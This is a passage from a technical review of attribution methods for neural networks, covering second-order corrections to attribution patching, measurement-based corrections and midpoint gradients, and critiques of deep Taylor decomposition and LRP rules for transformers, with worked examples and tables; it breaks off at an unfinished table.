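| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

Zhang and Wang also report a fall from 7.41% to 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than. They leave out the other methods for this case because Gemma's tokeniser splits the two-digit numbers that the task needs as single tokens. That problem seems to affect both figures too, so they deserve little weight.

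### Computing the quadratic term

The correction needs $\delta^\top H\delta$, but it doesn't need the whole Hessian. It uses a Hessian-vector product, which takes two backward passes:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient $g=\nabla_a f$, keeping the record of how each entry of $g$ depends on $a$.
2. Form the number $g\cdot\delta$, with $\delta$ held constant.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to $a$. The result is the vector $H\delta$.
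4. Add $\tfrac12\,\delta\cdot(H\delta)$ to the first-order estimate.

For $f=a_1^2a_2$ at $(1,2)$ with $\delta=(1,1)$, the gradient is $(2a_1a_2,\;a_1^2)=(4,1)$, so the first-order estimate of the change in $f$ is 5. The second-order correction uses the gradient of $\nabla f\cdot\delta=2a_1a_2+a_1^2$, which is $(6,2)$ at $(1,2)$. Its dot product with $\delta$ is 8, and adding half of this to the first-order estimate gives 9. The true change is $12-2=10$.

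The multi-step version divides the replacement into $K$ equal parts, moves the activation along by one part at a time, and recomputes both derivatives at each stop:

$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\nabla f(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\Big],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\tfrac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

With two steps, the example gives $3.5+6.25=9.75$. The error falls from 1 to 0.25, in line with the $1/K^2$ bound.

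The correction works well on the name task in most models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one step reduces the error from 19.78% to 8.42%, and five steps reduce it to 3.54%.

In Pythia-410M, however, a single step more than doubles the error, from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to replacements too large for a single Taylor expansion. The attention-weight example shows how this can happen. If the score gap falls from 2 to −6, the weight changes by −0.88. The first-order estimate is close, at −0.84, but the quadratic term adds −2.56. The total is then −3.40, although an attention weight cannot fall by more than 1. For a change this large, the quadratic term becomes the main source of error. Adding a third-order term also failed on this task.

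### Large errors that remain after path integration

On factual completion, even the best corrections leave errors of 32% to 64%. This is puzzling because path integration should recover each head's true effect exactly, given enough points. Zhang and Wang make this point in an appendix and treat path integration as the upper limit on accuracy, but they do not explain why that limit is so low.

Using too few integration points is unlikely to explain the remaining error. On the Pythia-410M name task, path integration leaves an error of 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. The multi-step correction also levels off. If the whole one-step error of 47.48% came from the Taylor remainder, five steps should reduce it to about 2%, since the bound falls by a factor of 25, but the measured error is 18.03%. On factual completion, the five-step correction and path integration agree to within about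 half a percentage point in all three models where both ran, but both remain far from the measured effects.

One possible reason is that the output changes abruptly between sampled points on the path, though this becomes less likely as the number of points rises. Another is that the estimates and the patching runs do not make exactly the same replacement, or that rounding affects one of them. Zhang and Wang did not test any of these explanations.

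On the factual prompts, the first-order estimates clearly disagree with the measurements, but the assumption of a constant slope may explain only a small part of the disagreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, correcting for curvature removes only 4.5 of the 53.2 percentage points. Until someone finds the cause, it would be a mistake to read these figures as linearisation errors.

### Typical heads and important heads

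Zhang and Wang write that the one-step correction reduces the top-5 error for attention heads by 72–90%. The reductions in the table are much smaller, from 4% to 62%, apart from the case where the error rises. The larger figures match a different measure in their appendix, the median over all heads and prompts:

| Component | Model | First-order, median error (%) | One-step, median error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
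| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Whole residual stream vector | GPT-2 Small | 42.1 | 14.2 |
| Whole residual stream vector | Pythia-410M | 45.4 | 13.6 |
| Feed-forward layer output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 15.7 |
| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 |
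| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2 | 6.1 |

For Pythia-410M on factual prompts, the correction reduces the median error from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the error for the five most important heads only falls from 68.65% to 65.58%. The correction therefore leaves large errors in the few heads that a researcher is trying to find.

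The medians also agree with Nanda's 2023 report of his first trials on GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching matched activation patching well for small parts of the network, such as single heads, but poorly for whole residual stream vectors. Replacing a whole vector is a larger change, and it alters the vector's length and direction enough for normalisation to matter. By contrast, when Zhang and Wang patched sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2, about 2,500 per layer, the first-order estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects.

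The error also depends on the replacement value. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for heads was 7.4% when the second prompt had one random token, 16.1% when the replacement came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when it was zero. Input×Gradient also implicitly uses zero as the replacement, but for token embeddings rather than the outputs of heads.

Large errors can also put the wrong heads at the top of a ranking. On the name task, 78% to 88% of the five most important heads were among the five with the highest first-order scores. On factual completion, the overlap was only 31% in Pythia-410M, 47% in Gemma-2-2B and 46% in Llama-3.1-8B, so more than half of the five highest-scoring heads were not among the five most important. Those heads may still have had moderate effects, so the low overlap shows that attribution patching ranks some heads too highly, but not that it gives high scores to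 irrelevant ones.

One of the missed heads was head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, counting from zero. Its measured effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The first-order estimate was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all heads, the correction hardly changed the rankings, and it helped mostly near the cut-off between heads a researcher would keep and heads they would discard.

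### Curvature at the neuron and in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component rather than from the component's own non-linearity. Their main evidence is a comparison of two curvatures for a feed-forward neuron with input $z$ and activation function $\phi$: the local curvature, $\phi''(z)$, and the network curvature, which is the second derivative of the model's output with respect to $z$. Across three models, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local one, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Using $\tfrac12\phi''(z)\delta^2$ as a correction gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

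This test is less decisive than it looks. With $u=\phi(z)$ for the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2f}{dz^2}=\frac{d^2f}{du^2}\,\phi'(z)^2+\frac{df}{du}\,\phi''(z)$$

The neuron's own curvature affects the model's output only after being multiplied by $df/du$, which can be large, small or negative. The local correction omits this factor, so it could fail badly even if everything after the neuron were linear.

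For the neurons tested, however, the activation function itself seems to cause most of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the medians are 35.4% and 6.2%. The later layers are the same whether a neuron is patched before or after, so the activation function is the only extra step. This supports the suggestion by Kramár and colleagues to recompute the activation function exactly and use the gradient only for what follows.

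The conclusion is safer for attention heads. Patching a head's output comes after that head's softmax, so any error must come from later operations.

### A score for unreliable estimates

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, which despite its name is higher for less reliable estimates:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

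$\tilde R$ is the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. If the higher-order terms are small, $\tilde R$ is close to the error as a fraction of the estimate. A score of 0.05 then suggests an error of about 5%, and at a score of 1 the correction would either double the estimate or cancel it.

The score can detect saturation even when both derivatives are tiny, because it depends on their ratio. For the attention weight whose score gap falls from 4 to 0, $\tilde R$ is 1.9, while the actual error is 5.8 times the estimate. When the gap falls from 8 to 0, $\tilde R$ is 4 and the actual error is about 185 times the estimate. The score correctly flags both estimates but is a poor measure of how wrong they are. The same is true for the missed GPT-2 head, where $\tilde R$ was 1.32 and the actual error was 3.4 times the estimate.

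Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. They also used it to detect large errors, defined as those above 50%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, so a randomly chosen component with a large error had a higher score than a randomly chosen component without one 70% of the time. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the large errors but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of these had a large error.

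Detection was much better among the three quarters of components with the largest replacements or the largest true effects, where the area under the curve was above 0.97 in every model tested. The weak results therefore come from components with very small replacements or effects. This limits the score's use for finding irrelevant components with inflated estimates, because their true effects are by definition close to zero.

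The score is more useful for deciding where to use computation. On the GPT-2 name task, correcting only the heads with scores of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

### Other corrections on the same test

Integrated Hessians, designed to measure interactions between pairs of features, averages second derivatives along the path. It did worse than the five-step correction on all nine tasks where both were tested, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. Zhang and Wang attribute this to its giving $\delta^\top H\delta$ a weight of one quarter, when a Taylor correction needs one half.

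The missing quarter may come from how they applied the method. In the full definition, Integrated Hessians averages the first derivative along the path too. For a quadratic function $F(t)=gt+\tfrac12ht^2$, the two averages are

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 F'(\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta=g+\tfrac14h,\qquad \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,F''(\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta=\tfrac14h$$

and their sum is $g+\tfrac12h$, the exact effect. The result is therefore weak evidence against Integrated Hessians itself.

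GIM, which changes the backward pass through softmax, normalisation and multiplication, was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the GPT-2 name task, the top-5 error rose from 18.07% to 54.71%. The one exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2, where the error fell from 44.06% to 41.35%. Zhang and Wang caution that GIM has a different aim, to find sets of connections that together reproduce the model's behaviour. Its changes to the gradient are designed to favour joint effects, so it should do worse when the test replaces one head at a time.

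GIM did better on the median over all components. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, while AtP\* reduced it to 2.9% and the one-step correction to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\*, and their description of its GradDrop step differs from the procedure Kramár and colleagues published, so the AtP\* figure may not represent the original method.

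### When a correction costs more than a measurement

Activation patching needs one forward pass for each component. Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for that component needs a forward pass and two backward passes. A second-order correction therefore saves computation only if it handles many components at once.

For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, path integration with ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task. Zhang and Wang call this infeasible and report that their one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours in their largest models. But measuring the true effects takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, which they had to run anyway to calculate the errors.

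They describe a way to correct all the components together, with one pair of backward passes. In Pythia-410M, this takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. The difficulty is that $H\delta$ then contains every component's replacement. The part belonging to component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top(H\delta)_i=\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

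Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching $i$ alone. In the earlier example of two redundant tokens, $g=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, removing either token alone has no effect, and each token's own curvature is zero, so the correction for removing one token should be 0. The batched calculation would instead give each token a correction of −0.5, because these must sum to −1, the change from removing both.

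In real models, the interaction terms can be much larger than a component's own curvature, which is the term the correction needs. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compares the two for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on the name task, combining the interaction terms as the square root of their summed squares. The median ratio of interactions to own curvature rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77.2 for all 1,152. The researchers give each component a random sign and average over several draws. The interaction terms then cancel on average, which avoids a systematic error but leaves noise that grows with the number of interactions.

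In their timings, derivative corrections were also slow compared with exact patching. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, though they ran the patches in batches and the products one by one. On Gemma-2-9B, a five-step correction of 256 neurons took about 169 seconds per layer. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer, which leaves no approximation error, took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task.

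### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors this reveals to correct the remaining estimates. This can work if the errors follow a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts. Most of the errors had the same sign, and each component's error was similar across sets of prompts.

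The method, called Guided-AP, can work on a single prompt:

1. Rank the components in a layer by the size of their first-order estimates, divide the ranking into eight equal groups, and take 64 components evenly from the groups.
2. Patch these 64 and find the median of their remainders.
3. Patch the 192 other components with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median remainder to the estimate of every component not yet patched.

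The researchers compared this with spending the same time patching the components with the largest estimates. For feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the mean error by 17% on the name task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B.

The sample has to be representative. When the researchers took the median remainder from the components with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the Gemma name task. High-scoring neurons evidently have different errors from the rest.

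Rounding may cause part of the shared error. Rounding in the single baseline run would shift every measured effect by the same amount, and the median correction removes that shift. When the researchers recalculated the final output at higher precision, the improvement fell to between 10% and 23% in Gemma and from 11% to 4% in one Qwen3-14B task. Adding the same number to many estimates leaves their signed order unchanged, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking among the unmeasured components.

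The uncorrected estimates in this experiment were good. In Gemma-2-9B, the total absolute error in a layer was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total absolute effect. Replacing one neuron among 14,336 is a small change, even in a model with 42 layers.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's average error from earlier prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models without measurements on the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mostly on the prompts where its estimate was large.

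### Gradients at the midpoint

The choice of where to compute the gradient can matter more than adding a second derivative. Let $F(t)$ again be the output a fraction $t$ of the way through the replacement. If the third derivative is constant,

$$F(1)-F(0)-F'(\tfrac12)=\tfrac{1}{24}F'''$$

Using the slope at the midpoint removes the quadratic term from the error, because the changes in slope before and after the midpoint cancel. The attention weight whose score gap falls from 4 to 0 changes by −0.482. The estimate is −0.071 using the slope at the start and −0.420 using the slope at the midpoint.

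*Whose Effect Is It?* tests this in thirteen models by copying the whole residual stream vector at the last layer and last position. Its datasets mostly contain each pair of prompts in both directions. Averaging the starting slopes over both directions is the same as averaging $F'(0)$ and $F'(1)$, which has an error of $-\tfrac1{12}F'''$. The error from midpoint gradients should therefore be half as large and have the opposite sign. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and their median ratio was −0.52.

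The midpoint estimates were also accurate, with a median error of 0.05% to 3.8% depending on the model. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after this point, so the result doesn't show how errors grow through many layers. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which the researchers left out of these counts. It passes its logits through a $\tanh$ function to limit their size, and removing this step eliminated most of the difference.

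Estimating the effect of every component in a network with midpoint gradients takes at least as much compute as patching each one. The midpoint gradient for one head requires a separate run with only that head moved halfway to its patched value, and one could use that run to patch the head fully instead. Moving all the heads halfway together would require only one backward pass, but interactions between the heads would affect the result.

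### Errors and depth

If errors accumulated through the layers, components near the input should have larger errors than those near the output. The evidence within single models is mixed. As described earlier, the Hessian changes fastest for heads in the first layer of GPT-2, but Gemma-2-2B shows no clear trend across layers. In Pythia-410M on the name task, Zhang and Wang found the highest reliability scores among important heads in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which they identify as the layers that carry out the task. A head in the first layer has more curved operations after it, but that matters less if the replacement barely affects them.

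Neurons in the last layer give the clearest evidence that a large error doesn't require many later layers. To compare different output measures, Zhang and Wang patched 128 neurons in the final layer of Pythia-410M before their activation function. The neurons' own activation function and the model's final steps were enough to produce an error of 40.9% for the log-probability and 33.3% for the raw logit. Across all layers, the median error for neurons patched this way was 35.2%.

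Models with more layers do not have clearly larger errors. On the name task, the first-order errors at 12, 24, 26, 28 and 32 layers are 18.1%, 22.3%, 16.5%, 14.8% and 19.8%, which gives a rank correlation with depth of −0.2. On Greater-Than, the error falls from 44.1% at 12 layers to 19.5% at 32. On factual completion, the shallowest model has the largest error, and the deepest has the second largest.

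This comparison is only suggestive. The five models on the name task differ in width, training data, activation functions and how many heads they use for the task. The number of prompts ranges from 50 to 280. The error measure divides by the range of effects in each model, so a model with one very influential head can appear more accurate. The total number of layers is also a poor guide to how many layers follow the five most important heads.

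The unexplained errors that remain after path integration could also hide a trend. If we subtract the error left by the five-step correction as a rough allowance for them, the name-task figures become 15.1, 4.3, 10.0, 11.9 and 16.2 percentage points. These rise with depth from 24 layers onwards, but the 12-layer model has the second-highest value. Five models are too few to distinguish a weak trend from none.

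Comparing two models from one family removes some of these differences. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-2.8B has 32. For neurons patched before the activation function, the median errors are almost identical, at 35.2% and 35.4%. For neurons patched after it, the error rises from 4.3% to 6.2%. This rise is consistent with some error accumulating in later layers, but the larger model is also two and a half times as wide.

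When Zhang and Wang replaced one landmark with another in factual prompts, the second-order correction reduced the mean error by 59% in Pythia-410M and 54% in GPT-2. They attribute the slightly larger reduction in Pythia to its greater depth. But Pythia's uncorrected error was lower than GPT-2's, at 0.0027 compared with 0.0034, even though Pythia has twice as many layers.

A better test would be to train models that differ only in depth, or to compare similarly sized replacements of components in different layers of one model. These measurements show that first-order errors can be large in deep models, but not that depth is the reason.

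## Expanding the network one layer at a time

The first-order estimates described so far use a single gradient to approximate everything between a component and the output. Relevance propagation approximates each layer, or even each neuron, separately. It assigns each neuron a share of the output score, called its relevance, and divides that share among the neurons that feed it, under rules meant to conserve the total.

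Bach and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in 2015 under the name layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but their choice of rules was mostly heuristic. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues tried to derive such rules from Taylor's theorem.

### Root points and residuals

For a whole network $f$, the derivation starts from a root point $\tilde x$, an input close to $x$ at which $f(\tilde x)=0$. In one illustration, $f$ detects buildings in photographs, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root gives

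$$f(x)=\sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_p-\tilde x_p)+\varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one pixel, and the residual $\varepsilon$ contains all terms of second order and higher. The root point plays the same role as the replacement value in attribution patching, but the gradient is evaluated at the root point rather than at the actual input.

Finding a nearby root for a large network requires a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore uses a separate root point for each neuron:

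1. Set the relevance of the output neuron to its own value.
2. Take a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$, and treat $R_j$ as a function of the activations $x_i$ in the layer below.
3. Choose a root point for this function, which is a set of activations at which $R_j$ would be zero.
4. Give each neuron $i$ in the layer below the first-order term $\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}(x_i-\tilde x_i)$, with the derivative taken at the root.
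5. Add up the terms that neuron $i$ receives from all the neurons above it. The sum is $R_i$. Repeat until the input.

Every layer can leave a residual, so the output equals the total relevance of the inputs plus the residuals of all the layers. If each layer lost 1% of the relevance it received, more than a quarter would be missing after 32 layers.

A ReLU neuron leaves no residual if the root lies on the edge where the neuron switches off, because the neuron is linear between there and its actual input. Many points lie on this edge, and each way of choosing one gives a different rule. All the rules below have the form

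$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{k} q_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a weight.

| Rule | $q_{ij}$ | Root point | Intended inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $w_{ij}^2$ | The nearest one | Any real numbers |
| $z^+$ | $x_i w_{ij}^+$ | Shrinks only the inputs with positive weights | Activations that are never negative |
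| $z^{\mathcal B}$ | $x_i w_{ij}-l_i w_{ij}^+-h_i w_{ij}^-$ | Moves each input towards one of its limits, $l_i$ or $h_i$ | Pixels |

Montavon and colleagues prove that, for a network with one ReLU layer and no positive biases, these rules never give a negative score and the scores always sum to the output.

In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance $R_j$ also depends on the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues write $R_j$ as the neuron's activation times a factor from those layers, which they treat as constant because it depends only weakly on the activations below. The rules still redistribute all of $R_j$, so any error from this approximation changes how the relevance is divided but not the total.

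Montavon and colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on images that contained a digit from 0 to 3, which the network had to detect, next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. With one ReLU layer, squared gradients assigned considerable relevance to the image border, which contains no information. With two layers, both squared gradients and a Taylor expansion of the whole network gave noisy, incomplete maps, and Montavon and colleagues concluded that these methods do not work well in deeper networks. The deep Taylor maps were complete and conserved the total relevance exactly or nearly. They judged the maps by eye and by these formal properties, and did not remove pixels to see whether the output changed.

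### A two-layer example

Let the inputs be $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, and let

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(3x_2-x_1)=1,\qquad y=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)=4$$

The output has relevance 4. Its root point is $h_1=h_2=0$ and both slopes are 1, so $h_1$ receives 3 and $h_2$ receives 1.

Both inputs have positive weights into $h_1$, so the $z^+$ rule puts the root for $h_1$ at $(0,0)$. $x_1$ receives 2 of the relevance of $h_1$, and $x_2$ receives 1. Only $x_2$ has a positive weight into $h_2$, so the root for $h_2$ keeps $x_1$ at 2 and lowers $x_2$ to $\tfrac23$, which makes $3x_2-x_1$ zero. The first-order term is $3\times(1-\tfrac23)=1$, all of which goes to $x_2$.

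The total is 4 at the output, $3+1$ in the hidden layer and $2+2$ at the input. No layer leaves a residual.

| Input | Deep Taylor with the $z^+$ rule | Input×Gradient | Fall in $y$ when the input is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Removing $x_1$ does not change the output, because $h_1$ falls by 2 and $h_2$ rises by 2. Deep Taylor decomposition still gives $x_1$ half of the relevance, because the $z^+$ rule leaves out the negative weight through which $x_1$ lowers $h_2$. Input×Gradient correctly gives $x_1$ a score of zero, but it gives $x_2$ twice its actual effect, because $h_2$ reaches zero before $x_2$ does. Both methods' scores sum to 4, so conservation cannot be used to tell which scores are right.

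### The freedom to choose roots

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the theory places too few constraints on the scores. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region where one can choose a root. The method therefore cannot avoid the tiny linear regions that make it hard to expand a deep network all at once.

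They then consider root points that are locally constant, meaning that every input near the current one has the same root. In this case, the whole recursion reduces to

$$R(x)=R(\tilde x)+\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x)$$

With a root at zero and $R(0)=0$, the expansion is Input×Gradient for each entry. In the example above, if both hidden neurons use $(0,0)$ as their root, $h_1$ passes $(2,1)$ to the inputs and $h_2$ passes $(-2,3)$. These sum to the Input×Gradient scores $(0,4)$, so expanding each layer separately adds nothing to what an ordinary gradient gives.

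If the root points move with the input, the relevance each input receives depends on how they move. When the function above a hidden neuron has slope 1 in the neuron's activation $h$, and the root is $\tilde h(h)$, the neuron's relevance is $h-\tilde h(h)$. This relevance has slope $1-\tilde h'(h)$, which multiplies everything the neuron passes down. Two root functions can give the neuron the same relevance at the current activation but pass quite different amounts to the inputs, because their slopes differ.

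For example, let the roots in the hidden layer be

$$\tilde h_1=-0.5\,(h_1-3),\qquad \tilde h_2=1.5\,(h_2-1)$$

Both are zero at the actual activations, so the hidden neurons still have relevances of 3 and 1. Their slopes, however, are now 1.5 and −0.5. With the input roots kept at zero, the scores are

$$1.5\times(2,1)-0.5\times(-2,3)=(4,0)$$

The total is still 4, but all of it goes to the input that has no effect. Other root functions could produce any other pair of scores, since $(2,1)$ and $(-2,3)$ are not parallel. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify virtually any explanation.

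The argument undermines the claim that a derivation from Taylor's theorem makes the scores trustworthy, but it does not show that the rules in common use give bad scores, because no one would choose these particular roots. Sixt and Landgraf also checked where those rules place their roots, using 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network with three ReLU layers. For every rule they tried, the gradient at some of the roots differed from the gradient at the input, so those roots lay outside the input's linear region. Some roots gave the same output as the input, so they could not explain the output.

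Smooth activation functions would remove the restriction to a linear region, but each step of the recursion would then take another derivative, so a network with $n$ layers would involve derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these would behave.

### Positive rules in deep networks

In 2020, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf reported a fault in the positive rules that gets worse with depth. At each layer, the $z^+$ rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix of rank one, which produces the same pattern of scores whatever relevances it multiplies.

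Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends two-thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one-third to that neuron's neighbor. If the first neuron starts with all the relevance, the split is 67% to 33% after one layer and 50.2% to 49.8% after five. If the second neuron starts with all of it, the split after five layers is 49.8% to 50.2%. The scores at the bottom barely depend on which output one is explaining. The sign restriction causes this, so it can happen even if every layer is exactly linear.

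Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) defended LRP against the 2020 criticism with a test on pictures of geometric objects. They found that a positive rule was particularly good at highlighting the object each question was about. They suggested that the collapse might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated this setup with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed with the question, but hardly at all when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network combining the question with the image features before the later layers. Relevant locations could therefore stand out even if the maps did not reflect those later layers.

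Another response is to change the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used positive rules only in the convolutional layers and a signed rule in the fully connected layers, which made the maps depend on the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this result but say that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. They also object that users have no principled way to choose among rules, and quote a 2019 overview of LRP that advises asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable.

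### Rules for transformers

Most versions of LRP for transformers use a signed rule for linear layers. It divides relevance in proportion to $x_iw_{ij}$, with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. For a single linear layer, this gives the exact effect of setting each input to zero. Softmax, normalisation and multiplication are harder to handle.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used a Taylor expansion for softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections. If such an operation $f$ has $n$ inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

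$$z_i=\frac{f(0)}{n}+x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The first term divides the operation's value at zero equally among the inputs. The second is Input×Gradient for this one operation. Voita and colleagues then drop negative contributions and rescale the rest so that they sum to the relevance being passed down.

The rescaling hides the remainder. In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, the scores are 4 and 0, and the first key's weight is 0.982. If both scores were zero, the weight would be 0.5, which is split equally to give each score 0.25. The gradient term adds 0.071 for the first score and nothing for the second. The contributions are therefore 0.321 and 0.25, and their sum is 0.411 less than the actual weight. After rescaling, the first score gets 56% of the relevance and the second gets 44%, even though the second score is already zero.

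Voita and colleagues used the method to measure how much translation models rely on the source sentence and how much on the words already translated. In a model trained on a million pairs of English and French sentences, the end-of-sentence token contributed much more than other source tokens, and the two tokens before it also contributed more than most. They suggest that the model may use these tokens to judge the distance to the end or the tone of the sentence. But they chose the positive rule partly because heatmaps that included negative evidence did not look reasonable to them, so the scores alone are weak evidence about what the model uses.

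Ali and colleagues avoid expanding softmax by treating attention weights as constants, and they treat normalisation scales the same way. All the relevance that reaches a head's output therefore goes to the value vectors, and none to the queries or keys.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, does pass relevance to queries and keys. It gives half of the relevance of a product to each factor. For softmax, it uses Input×Gradient at that layer. If attention weight $A_i$ has relevance $R_i$, the relevance of its score $s_i$ is

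$$s_i\Big(R_i-A_i\sum_k R_k\Big)$$

In the saturated example, if the first attention weight has relevance 1, its score receives $4\times(1-0.982)=0.07$, the other score rightly receives zero, and the remaining 0.93 is lost. Setting the first score to zero would remove 49% of the weight, so 0.07 is far too small.

The result also depends on an arbitrary offset in the scores. Adding 10 to scores of 4 and 0 leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances become 0.25 and −0.18.

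The table summarises these rules, with square brackets around anything that the backward pass treats as a constant.

| Operation | Used by | Rule | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Voita and colleagues | Positive part of $z_i$, rescaled | Higher-order terms and negative contributions |
| Attention | Ali and colleagues | $\sum_i [A_{ij}]\,x_i$ | Effects through queries and keys |
| Normalisation | Ali and colleagues | $(x-\text{mean})/[\text{standard deviation}]$ | Effects through the scale |
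| Activation function (SiLU) | Most versions of LRP | $x\,[\sigma(x)]$ | Changes in how far the gate is open |
| Product $uv$ | AttnLRP | $\tfrac12uv+[\tfrac12uv]$ | Half of each factor's own effect |
| Softmax | AttnLRP | Input×Gradient at that layer | Higher-order terms, and sometimes most of the total |

The product rule leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient of each factor. Arras and colleagues prove that altering a few operations in this way and then applying Input×Gradient gives both LRP and AttnLRP. On BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, this was nearly twice as fast as a toolbox that computed each relevance score explicitly. These methods therefore still use a linear approximation, but of an altered network.

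### The order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP can give different attributions for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. Let $y=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y=24$. If the network multiplies the first two inputs first, the halving rule assigns the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the rule assigns them 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

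You and colleagues also trained small image classifiers using attention without softmax, which allows the multiplications to be done in either order. The two orders gave identical outputs, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither order's scores correlated much with the effect of removing each pixel (0.07 and −0.07). Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering.

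*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes defining LRP rules for basic tensor operations instead of whole layers, so any new architecture built from those operations needs no new rules. If the rule for multiplication splits relevance equally, the scores could still depend on how a programmer groups the operations.

### Tests on language models

Arras and colleagues compared several methods on a grammar task with 29,000 examples. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the researchers used each method to explain the difference between the two logits. They then counted how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, using only examples that the model got right.

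They also included ALTI-Logit, which treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants too. It traces relevance back through attention but stops at the feed-forward layers. The table gives the results in per cent, and "LRP" refers to the rules of Ali and colleagues.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
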